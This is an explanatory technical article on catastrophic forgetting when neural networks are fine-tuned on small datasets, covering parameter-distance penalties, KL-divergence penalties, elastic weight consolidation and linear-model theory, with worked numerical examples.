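# Catastrophic forgetting when neural networks are fine-tuned on small datasets, and how parameter-distance and KL-divergence penalties limit it

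## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the two kinds of penalty

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on new data makes it perform much worse on data it used to handle well. It is a common side effect of fine-tuning, in which developers further train a finished network on a comparatively small set of examples. Many remedies keep the new network close to the old one. Parameter-distance penalties limit changes to the network's internal numbers, called parameters, while KL-divergence penalties limit changes to its outputs.

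### How fine-tuning works

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into probabilities over possible outputs. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, has 110 million of them. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.91.

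To lower the loss, a training program computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The program then moves every parameter slightly the other way:

new θ = old θ − η · gradient

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η is the learning rate, a small number. If η is 0.01, a parameter at 0.50 whose gradient is 2 moves to 0.48. Training consists of many such steps, each on a small batch of examples. Fine-tuning uses the same steps but starts from θ0, the parameters of an already trained network called the base model.

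*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a language model that completes a sentence about the marathon world record with the name Eliud Kipchoge. After another athlete breaks the record, the operator collects a few sentences with the new name and takes gradient steps until the model produces it. A model spreads each fact over many parameters, and each parameter affects many facts, so the steps that update the record holder also disturb answers about glaciers and birthplaces. The loss doesn't increase when this happens, because it covers only the few sentences about the record.

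The goal is to minimise the loss on the new examples while letting the average loss on earlier data rise by no more than some small δ. Zhu and colleagues start from this formulation but set it aside because checking the condition over all the earlier data takes too much computation. Often the earlier data isn't even available. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, mention data that was never recorded, is proprietary or is too cumbersome to reuse. Both kinds of penalty replace the condition on the old loss with something easier to compute.

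### From 1989 to 2018

Early researchers knew that new training would disturb old learning, but some expected the effect to be mild. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*).

McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with addition problems. They trained a network on the 17 additions that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the additions that involve a two. Within one to five passes, its accuracy on the first set had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass it was zero. In a comparable experiment, people who learned one set of word pairs and then a conflicting set forgot the old pairs gradually. Ratcliff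 found the same rapid forgetting in other small networks in 1990.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) draws on the first decade of work to explain that a network generalises well because all its knowledge shares a single set of weights, and that this sharing also lets new learning overwrite old. French treats forgetting as an extreme case of an older problem, the tension between stability and plasticity, in which a system has to be sensitive to new input without being severely disrupted by it. Any remedy that only adds stability will reduce plasticity to some extent, so each remedy needs to be judged on both.

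Many remedies of the 1990s tried to reduce the overlap between the network's internal codes for different inputs. Others mixed old examples into the new training set. In 1995 Robins replaced the old examples with made-up ones, which he produced by feeding random inputs to the trained network and recording its outputs. This worked less well than using the real examples, but it is a clear precursor of the penalties on outputs.

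Modern versions of both penalties appeared in 2013 in speech recognition, where engineers adapt a general model to one speaker from a few recordings. Yu, Yao and colleagues penalised changes in the output probabilities in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. Liao, at Google, instead used a penalty that pulled the weights towards those of the speaker-independent model.

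For image classification, Li and Hoiem's June 2016 method preserves the old network's outputs while using only the new task's images. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) that December and appeared in a journal in 2017. EWC penalizes changes to each parameter more strongly the more the old task relied on it. A replication with the same title (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly impaired new learning.

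Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) introduced L2-SP, a penalty on the squared distance from θ0 (SP stands for "starting point"), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They objected to weight decay, the standard penalty, which pulls every parameter towards zero. That makes sense for a network that starts from random values, but in fine-tuning it pulls the network away from what it has already learned. The idea of shrinking towards a chosen target was old in statistics. Their main aim was better accuracy on the new task from few images, with retention of the old task secondary, so L2-SP's success on the new task is only indirect evidence about forgetting.

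### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting is most often measured by the drop in accuracy on earlier data, found by testing the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse, and the rise in loss shows damage earlier. If the probability of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer still counts as correct and accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

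Accuracy can change little even when fine-tuning changes many individual predictions. Suppose a base model correctly answers 800 of 1,000 questions from earlier tasks, and fine-tuning breaks 60 of those answers but repairs 50 others. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, yet at least 110 predictions (11%) have changed. In a deployed system, these changes can matter more than the net score because users notice when answers that used to be right are now wrong.

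French describes a "savings" measure of how deep the forgetting goes, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from the study of human memory. It records how long a network takes to relearn the old data when retrained on it. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered very quickly, though later work found cases where they did not.

Accuracy on the new examples doesn't measure forgetting. In the marathon case, the operator sees the new name and concludes that the correction worked, but would see the same thing if the model now got every other answer wrong. Averaging old and new accuracy only partly solves the problem. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network with 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that learned nothing and kept everything, so the two figures need to be reported separately. An experimenter can learn more by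 varying the strength of the remedy and recording both figures at each setting, which gives a curve showing the learning–retention trade-off. To test new learning fairly, Zhu and colleagues word their test questions differently from the training sentences.

### Limiting the movement of the parameters

The movement of the parameters is d = θ − θ0, and dᵢ is the movement of parameter i. There are three usual ways to turn d into a single distance. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the dᵢ². The L∞ distance is the largest movement of any single parameter. The Fisher-weighted distance multiplies each dᵢ² by a number Fᵢ before summing.

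These distances can give quite different values for the same change. If a million parameters each move by 0.001, the L2 distance is 1, the same as if a single parameter moved by 1. The L∞ distance is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The weights Fᵢ come from the Fisher information, which says how strongly a small parameter change alters the output probabilities. EWC and the Fisher version of L2-SP keep only its diagonal, one number per parameter:

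Fᵢ = average over earlier inputs x of Σₖ p(k|x) · (∂ log p(k|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Fᵢ measures how strongly the base model's output probabilities depend on parameter i. It is computed by squaring the rate at which the log-probability of each possible output k changes with parameter i, then averaging the squares over the earlier inputs and over k, with each k weighted by the probability the base model gives it. A parameter with Fᵢ = 10 that moves by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one with Fᵢ = 0.1 adds the same amount if it moves by 1.

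Any of these distances can serve as a penalty or as a norm constraint. A penalty adds a term, weighted by λ, to the loss on the new examples. A norm constraint sets a hard limit δ on the distance, and if a gradient step takes the parameters past that limit, the program moves them back within it.

| Distance | Penalty added to the new loss | Norm constraint | How to get back inside |
|---|---|---|---|
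| L2 | (λ/2) Σ dᵢ² | √(Σ dᵢ²) ≤ δ | Shrink all of d by one factor |
| L∞ | λ · (largest size of any dᵢ) | every dᵢ between −δ and δ | Clip each dᵢ separately |
| Fisher-weighted | (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ dᵢ² | ½ Σ Fᵢ dᵢ² ≤ δ | Shrink all of d by one factor |

The L∞ distance is awkward as a penalty, since its gradient acts only on whichever parameter has moved furthest, but it is very simple to apply as a constraint. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applies this constraint in a fact-editing baseline, which clamps each weight to within ε of its original value at every gradient step.

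For linear models, a penalty and a constraint are interchangeable, because for every limit δ some λ leads to the same solution. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, argue that this equivalence fails for deep networks. The squared L2 penalty pulls parameter i back with strength λdᵢ, which is zero at θ0 and grows as the parameter moves away. The final distance therefore depends on the loss gradient from the new examples as well as on λ, whereas a constraint caps the distance at δ. Gouk and colleagues set a separate limit for each layer, so a developer can allow larger changes in the layers that most need them.

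The size of a hard limit δ still matters. A tiny δ preserves the old answers but prevents the model from learning the correction, while a huge δ never restricts training, so the result is the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Limiting the change in the outputs

Parameter distance is a proxy. Swap two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, and the parameters have moved a long way while every output stays the same. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, found that the relation between parameter change and output change shifts even in the course of a single training run. The alternative is to penalise the output change itself, and for probabilities the usual measure is KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over outcomes k,

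KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ P(k) · ln( P(k) / Q(k) )

It is zero only when the two are equal, and the order matters. Take an earlier question with three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Forward KL, KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), averages under the base model's probabilities:

0.60 · ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.09) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.243 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.348

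Reverse KL, KL(fine-tuned ‖ base), averages under the fine-tuned model's:

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.09 · ln(0.09/0.30) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.365 − 0.108 − 0.023 = 0.234

Forward KL is larger here because the fine-tuned model gives almost no probability to answers that the base model considered plausible. If C's probability fell to zero, forward KL would become infinite, while reverse KL would stay below 0.3. Reverse KL is large when the fine-tuned model puts probability on an answer that was very unlikely under the base model. Both divergences measure any change in the probabilities, good or bad, so they are positive here even though A is still the top answer and, if A is correct, the loss has improved.

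A KL penalty takes the average divergence over a chosen set of inputs, multiplies it by λ, and adds the result to the loss on the new examples. A language model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the divergence is computed at each position in a text and then summed or averaged.

Li and Hoiem use a closely related penalty. They minimise the cross-entropy between the recorded old outputs and the current ones, which equals the forward KL plus a constant because the old outputs are fixed. They first flatten both distributions by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling, which makes small probabilities count for more. For example, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

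Yu and colleagues showed that a KL penalty amounts to changing the training target. Suppose the operator wants to correct the model's answer to the table's question, and the right answer is B. The new label puts probability 1 on B, while the base model's distribution is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A forward KL penalty on this question with λ = 1 has the same optimum as training towards the midpoint of these two distributions, which is 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The penalty therefore pulls the model back towards the answer the operator is trying to remove.

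So the choice of inputs matters a great deal. A plain L2 or L∞ distance needs no inputs at all, only a copy of θ0. The Fisher-weighted distance needs earlier inputs once, to compute the Fᵢ before fine-tuning starts. A KL penalty needs inputs throughout, and there are three obvious sources:

- The new examples are always at hand. They work well when old and new inputs have similar structure, as with two sets of natural photographs, but van de Ven and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this in general.
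- Stored earlier inputs are the most direct choice, where they exist. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples estimate an output distance (theirs was a squared difference, not KL) to within a few percent.
- Generic text, of the kind a language model saw in its original training, is a compromise for developers who have no earlier data of their own.

Storing old examples is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because EWC also needs extra storage. For one small digit classifier, Benjamin and colleagues calculated that EWC has to keep 1,148,820 extra numbers, about as many as there are pixels in 1,465 of the digit images.

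### Retraining, replay and some terms from language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce given answers, token by token. The answers come from people or other models, so they may be text the model itself would rarely write.

On-policy training samples outputs from the model being trained and makes each one more or less likely according to its score. Reverse KL is an average over the same distribution, so these samples can also be used to estimate it.

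LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains an addition to each, built as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move but doesn't limit how far they move.

Replay mixes earlier data, or a substitute for it, into the fine-tuning data, so the loss again includes a term for the old answers. When the substitute is a set of inputs labelled with the base model's output probabilities, replay is nearly the same as a KL penalty.

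Full retraining uses the earlier and new data together, starting either from scratch or from the base model. Researchers usually use it as the baseline for methods that need less compute, and Li and Hoiem treat joint training on old and new tasks as an upper bound on their method's performance.

Retraining on corrected text is a flawed standard for judging small corrections. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone would first have to find and change every mention of the old fact in the training text, which is hard in an unstructured corpus. Even then, the retrained model should be only about as accurate on the corrected facts as on any others. If it answers half of all questions correctly, it will get about half of the corrections right, which is too few for an operator with a handful of known errors to fix.

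## Theory: why a few new examples damage old predictions

Fine-tuning can damage old predictions even in a linear model with two parameters, where a reader can check every number by hand.

### A model with two parameters

The model is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with one parameter for each of two input features. The base model has θ0 = (1, 1). The earlier data consist of 100 copies of the input (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), all with target 1. The loss is half the summed squared error, which is zero for the base model because it predicts all 101 targets correctly.

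Then one new example arrives, the input (1, 1) with target 4. The base model outputs 2, so the error is 2. A movement d = (d₁, d₂) changes this error to 2 − d₁ − d₂. It also shifts the output on each (1, 0) input by d₁ and on the (0, 1) input by d₂, so the old loss rises by

½ (100 d₁² + d₂²) = 50 d₁² + ½ d₂²

Moving θ₁ therefore costs a hundred times as much as moving θ₂ by the same amount. Five ways of learning the new example give these results:

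| Method | Movement d | Length of d | New error left | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 50.5 |
| Exact fit that least disturbs the earlier data | (0.02, 1.98) | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 12.6 |
| KL penalty on the new input alone, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 12.6 |
| Full retraining | (0.01, 0.995) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

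Both features of the new input equal 1, so the two entries of the gradient are equal and plain fine-tuning moves both parameters by the same amount at every step. Training stops at (1, 1), where the error on the new example is zero. But any movement with d₁ + d₂ = 2 fits the new example just as well. The one that least disturbs predictions on the earlier data minimises 50 d₁² + ½ d₂² along that line, which requires d₂ = 100 d₁, so d₁ = 2/101 and d₂ = 200/101.

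An L2 penalty of strength 2 adds d₁² + d₂² to the new loss. The penalty is the same for both parameters, so they still move by the same amount t, and minimising ½(2 − 2t)² + 2t² gives t = ½. A norm constraint can have the same effect. For example, training with an L∞ limit of 0.5 also ends at (0.5, 0.5).

A KL penalty compares probability distributions, so we treat the model's output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Half the squared error is then the negative log-probability of the target, up to a constant. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared difference of their means, in either order. On the new input the mean shifts by s = d₁ + d₂, and minimising the loss plus the penalty, ½(2 − s)² + ½s², gives s = 1. Gradient descent from θ0 changes both parameters equally, so d₁ = d₂ = 0.5. The output becomes 3, halfway between the old answer and the new label,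 as expected from Yu and colleagues' argument about shifted targets.

No parameters fit all 102 examples. Retraining on all of them divides the error almost equally between the new example and the single example with input (0, 1), because each counts once in the loss.

The new example determines only the sum d₁ + d₂. It does not determine the difference between d₁ and d₂, which strongly affects the old loss. Larger models have far more undetermined combinations of parameters. To the extent that a linear model describes BERT-Base, ten examples with one output each determine at most ten combinations of its 110 million parameters, and the new loss does not depend on the others.

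Fine-tuning damages old predictions through the features that new and old inputs share. Here it changes θ₁ because the new input uses the first feature, which a hundred earlier inputs also use. If the new input had been (0, 1) with the same error of 2, θ₁ would not have changed and the old loss would have risen by only 2.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give a general formula for this effect under an L2 penalty:

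shift in old outputs = K(old, new) · (K(new, new) + λI)⁻¹ · new errors

Each entry of K is the overlap between two inputs, which in a linear model is their inner product. The overlap of (1, 0) with (1, 1) is 1, and the overlap of (1, 1) with itself is 2. With no penalty, the formula gives a shift of 1 × ½ × 2 = 1 on every earlier input, and 101 such shifts raise the loss by 50.5. With λ = 2, each shift is 1 × ¼ × 2 = ½, and the loss rises by 12.6.

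A developer could compute this shift before training begins. With squared error, the formula is exact when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer. When fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, the formula is approximate and uses inner products of gradients instead of inner products of inputs. On image-classification tasks learned one after another, Hidekel and Raviv found that predicted and actual shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

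The longest movement in the table does about 1/25 as much damage as plain fine-tuning, so staying close to θ0 doesn't guarantee retention. The L2 penalty shortens the movement but doesn't change its direction. For the same reduction in new error, moving in the direction (1, 1) raises the old loss 25.5 times as much as moving in the direction (0.02, 1.98). Raising λ to about 18 would limit the rise in old loss to 0.50, the same as with full retraining, but would leave the new error at 1.80. Tuning λ only moves the model along one learning–retention curve, and reaching a better curve requires information about the earlier data.

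### When a penalty reproduces full retraining

To match full retraining without the old data, fine-tuning needs the curvature of the old loss, meaning how steeply that loss rises in each direction away from the original parameters θ0. In a linear model with squared error, a penalty weighted by this curvature gives exactly the same parameters as retraining on the old and new data together.

To prove this, let eₙ be the base model's error on earlier example n. After a movement d, the error is eₙ − d·xₙ, so the old loss is

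L_old(θ0 + d) = ½ Σₙ (eₙ − d·xₙ)² = L_old(θ0) − d·Σₙ eₙxₙ + ½ dᵀHd

H is the curvature matrix, the sum of xₙxₙᵀ over the earlier examples, and dᵀHd is shorthand for the sum of dᵢHᵢⱼdⱼ over all pairs of parameters. If θ0 minimises the old loss, its gradient there is zero, so Σₙ eₙxₙ = 0 and the middle term vanishes. It follows that

L_new(θ0 + d) + ½ dᵀHd = L_new(θ0 + d) + L_old(θ0 + d) − L_old(θ0)

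The left side is the new loss plus the penalty. The right side is the full-retraining objective minus a constant, and the constant doesn't change where the minimum lies.

In the example, H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the penalty is 50 d₁² + ½ d₂² and the result is (0.01, 0.995). A KL penalty of strength 1, summed over the earlier inputs, gives the same result because each input contributes ½(d·xₙ)². The KL penalty in the table does 25 times as much damage as retraining only because it uses the wrong input.

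The proof assumes that the gradient at θ0 is zero. If the developer stopped the original training early, it isn't, and the penalty needs an extra term for the gradient. The proof also assumes the right penalty strength, because doubling the penalty amounts to retraining with every earlier example counted twice. The largest practical obstacle is the size of H, which has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 12 quadrillion entries for BERT-Base.

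*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equivalence for linear regression with weight decay, and stores H as a small set of weighted inputs. In the example, (1, 0) with weight 100 and (0, 1) with weight 1 replace all 101 earlier inputs. In general, the method needs no more stored vectors than there are independent directions among the earlier inputs, however many examples there are.

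Outside squared error, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so one fixed matrix no longer describes the old loss. In *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, Khan and Swaroop (2021) combined a parameter-distance penalty with a penalty on outputs. For generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, this reproduces the gradient of the old loss exactly if the developer keeps all the earlier inputs. They also proved that a much smaller memory could do the same for logistic regression, but computing its weights still requires all the earlier data. Jung and colleagues therefore use approximate weights. On an ImageNet task split into stages, a memory 2% the size of the data gave 74% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for training on everything at once.

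*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) argues that some storage beyond θ0 is unavoidable. Even if some parameters are optimal for both the old and the new task, no algorithm can identify them once the old data are gone unless the stored information shows that they are optimal for the old task. The paper's idealised learner stores the entire set of parameters that are optimal for the earlier tasks and minimises the new loss within that set. If all the tasks share an optimum, this learner never forgets and finds the same solutions as joint training. The tasks in the two-parameter example share no optimum because the old and new targets conflict.

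### Theorems on sequences of linear tasks

A model can forget earlier tasks even when they don't conflict with later ones. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, assume that a single parameter vector of bounded length fits every task perfectly, and that the inputs are bounded. Each task has fewer independent inputs than the model has parameters. They train the model on one task at a time until its error on that task is zero, and define forgetting as its average squared error on the tasks seen so far.

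Gradient descent takes the model to the exact fit nearest to its previous parameters in L2 distance, as it did with (1, 1) above. Under a comparable theorem, on-policy training finds the solution nearest in KL divergence. The nearest fit in L2 distance can still disturb old answers. For example, suppose two tasks have one input each, and the inputs have length 1 and an angle φ between them. Once the model has learned the old input from a start at zero, its error on the new one is at most sin φ, because the two inputs overlap. Correcting that error shifts the old output by cos φ times the error. The squared error on the old input is therefore at most sin²φ · cos²φ, which is zero at 0° and 90° and reaches its maximum of ¼ at 45°.

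Evron and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with many inputs, the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to sets of directions. After a single pass, forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar. If training alternates between the tasks many times, forgetting is worst when they are nearly identical, because each alternation corrects very little.

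When k tasks are each seen once, worst-case forgetting comes within order 1/√k of its maximum of 1, so it can be nearly total in long sequences. Evron and colleagues construct such a sequence by making neighbouring tasks similar, so that the parameters hardly approach the common solution, and by placing the last task's solutions almost at right angles to those of most earlier tasks.

Revisiting tasks in a fixed cycle or in random order removes this worst case. For random order, the bound on expected forgetting after k tasks is 9(p − r)/k, where p is the number of parameters and r is the average number of independent inputs per task. With 110 million parameters and few inputs per task, this bound is too loose to be useful until k approaches a billion. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proved a bound of order 1/k^¼ that doesn't depend on p, but halving it takes sixteen times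 as many tasks.

The results above don't use a penalty. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) adds an L2 penalty on the distance from the previous task's parameters, still assuming that one vector fits everything and that tasks arrive in random order. A well-chosen fixed penalty strength improves the bound to order (log k)/k. Increasing the strength from task to task improves it to order 1/k, and no method can have a faster worst-case rate. For 100 tasks, the strength rises from about 4.3R² to about 219R², where R measures the scale of the inputs. Limiting the number of gradient steps per task gives the same guarantees, so early stopping acts here much like a parameter-distance penalty. The paper leaves open whether plain training could also achieve these rates.

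The best penalty strength is different in the average case. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko et al., 2026) assumes random inputs with independent features, allows errors in the labels, and lets the correct parameters vary from task to task around a common mean. It calculates the expected error exactly in the limit of many inputs and parameters. The best fixed strength grows as T/ln T, where T is the number of tasks, but it falls to zero when the labels contain no errors and all tasks share the same correct parameters.

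This is compatible with the result of Levinstein and colleagues, who bound the training loss on the worst possible noiseless tasks. In Karpel and colleagues' setting, a penalty slows learning but keeps the model from fitting each task's noise and peculiarities. They suggest tuning λ on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 100 for a sequence of 1,000. The scaling also held roughly in a small neural network trained on 500 digit images with a fifth of the labels flipped. But a developer who fine-tunes only once can't use it to choose λ, because it applies to long sequences of tasks.

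*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) proves that, for two linear tasks, a stronger L2 penalty reduces forgetting but also reduces how much of the new task is learned. The penalty only partly solves the problem when the tasks are dissimilar. In *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues compare uniform and weighted penalties when one parameter vector generates all the labels, with some noise. They find that fitting the new task exactly leaves an error that more accurate old parameters would not reduce.

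Zhao and colleagues also construct a two-parameter case in which the old inputs vary mostly along one feature and the new inputs along the other. In this case, a uniform L2 penalty, even at its best strength, can produce an error arbitrarily many times larger than that of a weighted penalty. The best weighted penalty has an error of the same order as training on all the data together. Their main proof assumes that all tasks share the same principal directions of variation. Levinstein and colleagues object that this assumption rules out interference between misaligned features and leaves noise as the only cause of forgetting. Zhao and colleagues argue that similar results hold without it.

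Even a penalty that uses the full curvature matrix can fail to prevent forgetting in classification. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves that a Fisher-weighted penalty prevents all forgetting in linear regression when one parameter vector fits every task, but gives a counterexample for classification. The old task has two inputs at right angles, for which the Fisher matrix is proportional to the identity, so the weighted penalty is an L2 penalty. The parameters that classify both inputs correctly by a sufficient margin form a region with edges, and θ0 sits at its corner. The penalty grows equally fast in every direction, so it discourages harmless movement into the region as much as harmful movement out of it.

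### How KL divergence relates to Fisher information

A deep network's output probabilities aren't a simple function of its parameters, but for a small enough movement a quadratic approximates the KL divergence well. For one input, write pₖ(θ) for the probability of output k. The forward KL is

KL = Σₖ pₖ(θ0) · [ln pₖ(θ0) − ln pₖ(θ0 + d)]

Let gₖ be the gradient of ln pₖ at θ0 and Hₖ its matrix of second derivatives. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

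ln pₖ(θ0 + d) ≈ ln pₖ(θ0) + gₖ·d + ½ dᵀHₖd

The first-order terms cancel when summed over the outputs. Since pₖgₖ is the gradient of pₖ itself, Σₖ pₖgₖ is the gradient of Σₖ pₖ, and the probabilities always sum to 1. For the second-order terms, differentiating twice shows that pₖHₖ equals the second derivative of pₖ minus pₖgₖgₖᵀ. The second derivatives of the pₖ also sum to zero. What remains is −Σₖ pₖgₖgₖᵀ, which is minus the Fisher information F, and therefore

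KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

Many papers write the movement as Δ and the result as ½ΔᵀFΔ. Averaging over inputs replaces F with its average, whose diagonal entries are the Fᵢ used in the Fisher-weighted distance. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula as a special case of a rule that also covers other measures of output change, each with its own matrix in place of F.

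When the parameters change only slightly, a KL penalty and a full Fisher-weighted penalty on the same inputs are approximately the same. In the Gaussian linear model, the Fisher matrix F for one input x is xxᵀ and the approximation is exact, which is why the KL penalty on the earlier inputs matched retraining.

To this order, the reverse and forward KL are equal, so a large gap between them shows that the change is too large for the approximation to hold. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the two divergences were 0.348 and 0.234, so a quadratic already describes that change poorly.

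### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

EWC came from a Bayesian argument. If the old and new data are independent given the parameters, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | old, new) = log p(new | θ) + log p(θ | old) + constant

The term log p(new | θ) is minus the new loss. The old data enter only through the posterior p(θ | old), which describes how plausible each parameter setting is after the original training. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ0. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the old data become a quadratic penalty on d.

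The shape of the Gaussian comes from the curvature of the old loss at θ0. If the model's probabilities match how often each label really occurs, the average curvature per example equals the Fisher information. With N earlier examples, and leaving aside any prior from before the original training, the objective to minimise is the summed new loss plus (N/2) dᵀFd. Keeping only the diagonal of F makes this affordable:

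summed new loss + (N/2) Σᵢ Fᵢdᵢ²

In practice, developers tune λ instead of using N. If the base model learned from a million examples and the new loss is an average over 100, the Bayesian value of λ is 10,000. The new examples then count as a hundred among a million, just as they would in retraining. An operator who wants a correction to take effect usually needs to give it more weight than that.

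Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, derive the same penalty without Bayesian reasoning. They replace the old loss with its second-order Taylor approximation around the old parameters. A diagonal curvature matrix gives EWC, and a matrix that also keeps some interactions between parameters gives Kronecker-factored Laplace. They conclude from their theoretical results that an accurate curvature matrix is important.

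Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also give the KL penalty a Bayesian reading, as a prior that makes a fine-tuned model exponentially less plausible as its outputs diverge from the base model's. For small parameter changes, this prior is a Gaussian shaped by the Fisher information. But they define the penalty on the fine-tuning inputs, so the prior doesn't discourage parameter changes that leave the outputs on those inputs unchanged. Such changes can still damage the model's earlier answers to other inputs. Their method also replays ordinary web text, which constrains some of these changes.

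### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic approximation to the KL divergence holds only for small changes, and corrections are often large. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.99, which is a log-odds of 4.6. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 0.1, the quadratic underestimates the KL divergence by about 3%. If it lowers the log-odds by 9.2, the probability of the right answer falls to 0.01. The forward KL divergence is then 4.50, but the quadratic gives 0.42, about one eleventh of the actual value. The Fisher information is small wherever the base model is confident, so a Fisher-weighted penalty can remain weak even when fine-tuning makes the model confidently choose the wrong answer where it was confidently right before.

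Dhawan and colleagues found cases where even the exact second-order approximation performed poorly on tasks learned in sequence, so better estimates of F can't fix these failures. They attribute the failures to treating the network as linear in its parameters, and propose an approximation that keeps the interactions between layers.

Using only the diagonal of F can also penalize movements that leave earlier outputs unchanged, because the diagonal omits interactions between parameters. In a version of the two-parameter example, the earlier data are 100 inputs (1, 1) with target 2, and the new input is (1, 0) with target 3. The movement (2, −2) corrects the error of 2 and leaves every earlier output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The full curvature matrix gives this movement a penalty of zero, but the diagonal, which contains 100 for each parameter, gives it a penalty of 400. Training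 with the diagonal penalty stops at a movement of about (0.02, 0), leaving an error of 1.98.

Hidekel and Raviv argue that a diagonal penalty can also miss the directions that most need protection. In their experiments, between one and six directions in the space of old outputs accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting, measured by squared change. A diagonal Fisher matrix weights each parameter separately, so it need not align with those directions. On a sequence of digit tasks, EWC reduced the change along them only from 305 to 263, while a penalty aimed directly at them reduced it to 2.

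Estimating F on the wrong inputs can be worse than having no penalty. If the developer in the original example had kept the (0, 1) input but none of the 100 others, the estimated Fisher information for θ₁ would be zero. Any amount of EWC would then push the whole correction onto θ₁, the parameter that most of the earlier data depend on. The movement would become (2, 0), and the old loss would rise by 200, four times as much as in plain fine-tuning. If the developer estimated F on the new input instead, both diagonal entries would be 1 and EWC would become an L2 penalty. Developers who fine-tune someone else's language model face a version of this problem when they estimate F on substitute text.

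Many implementations use the recorded labels to compute what is called the empirical Fisher, instead of averaging over the model's own output probabilities. Dhawan and colleagues warn that the empirical Fisher has weaker theoretical support and can behave differently. The two-parameter model is an extreme case because it fits every earlier target exactly, so all the gradients at the recorded labels are zero. The empirical Fisher is then zero too, and the penalty offers no protection.

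### A bound on forgetting per step

A different line of theory concerns the size of each training step. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that one step of gradient descent raises the old loss by at most

C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small η, the first term dominates. The theorem covers networks whose outputs are probabilities. It assumes bounded inputs, parameters that stay within a bounded region during fine-tuning, and activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives.

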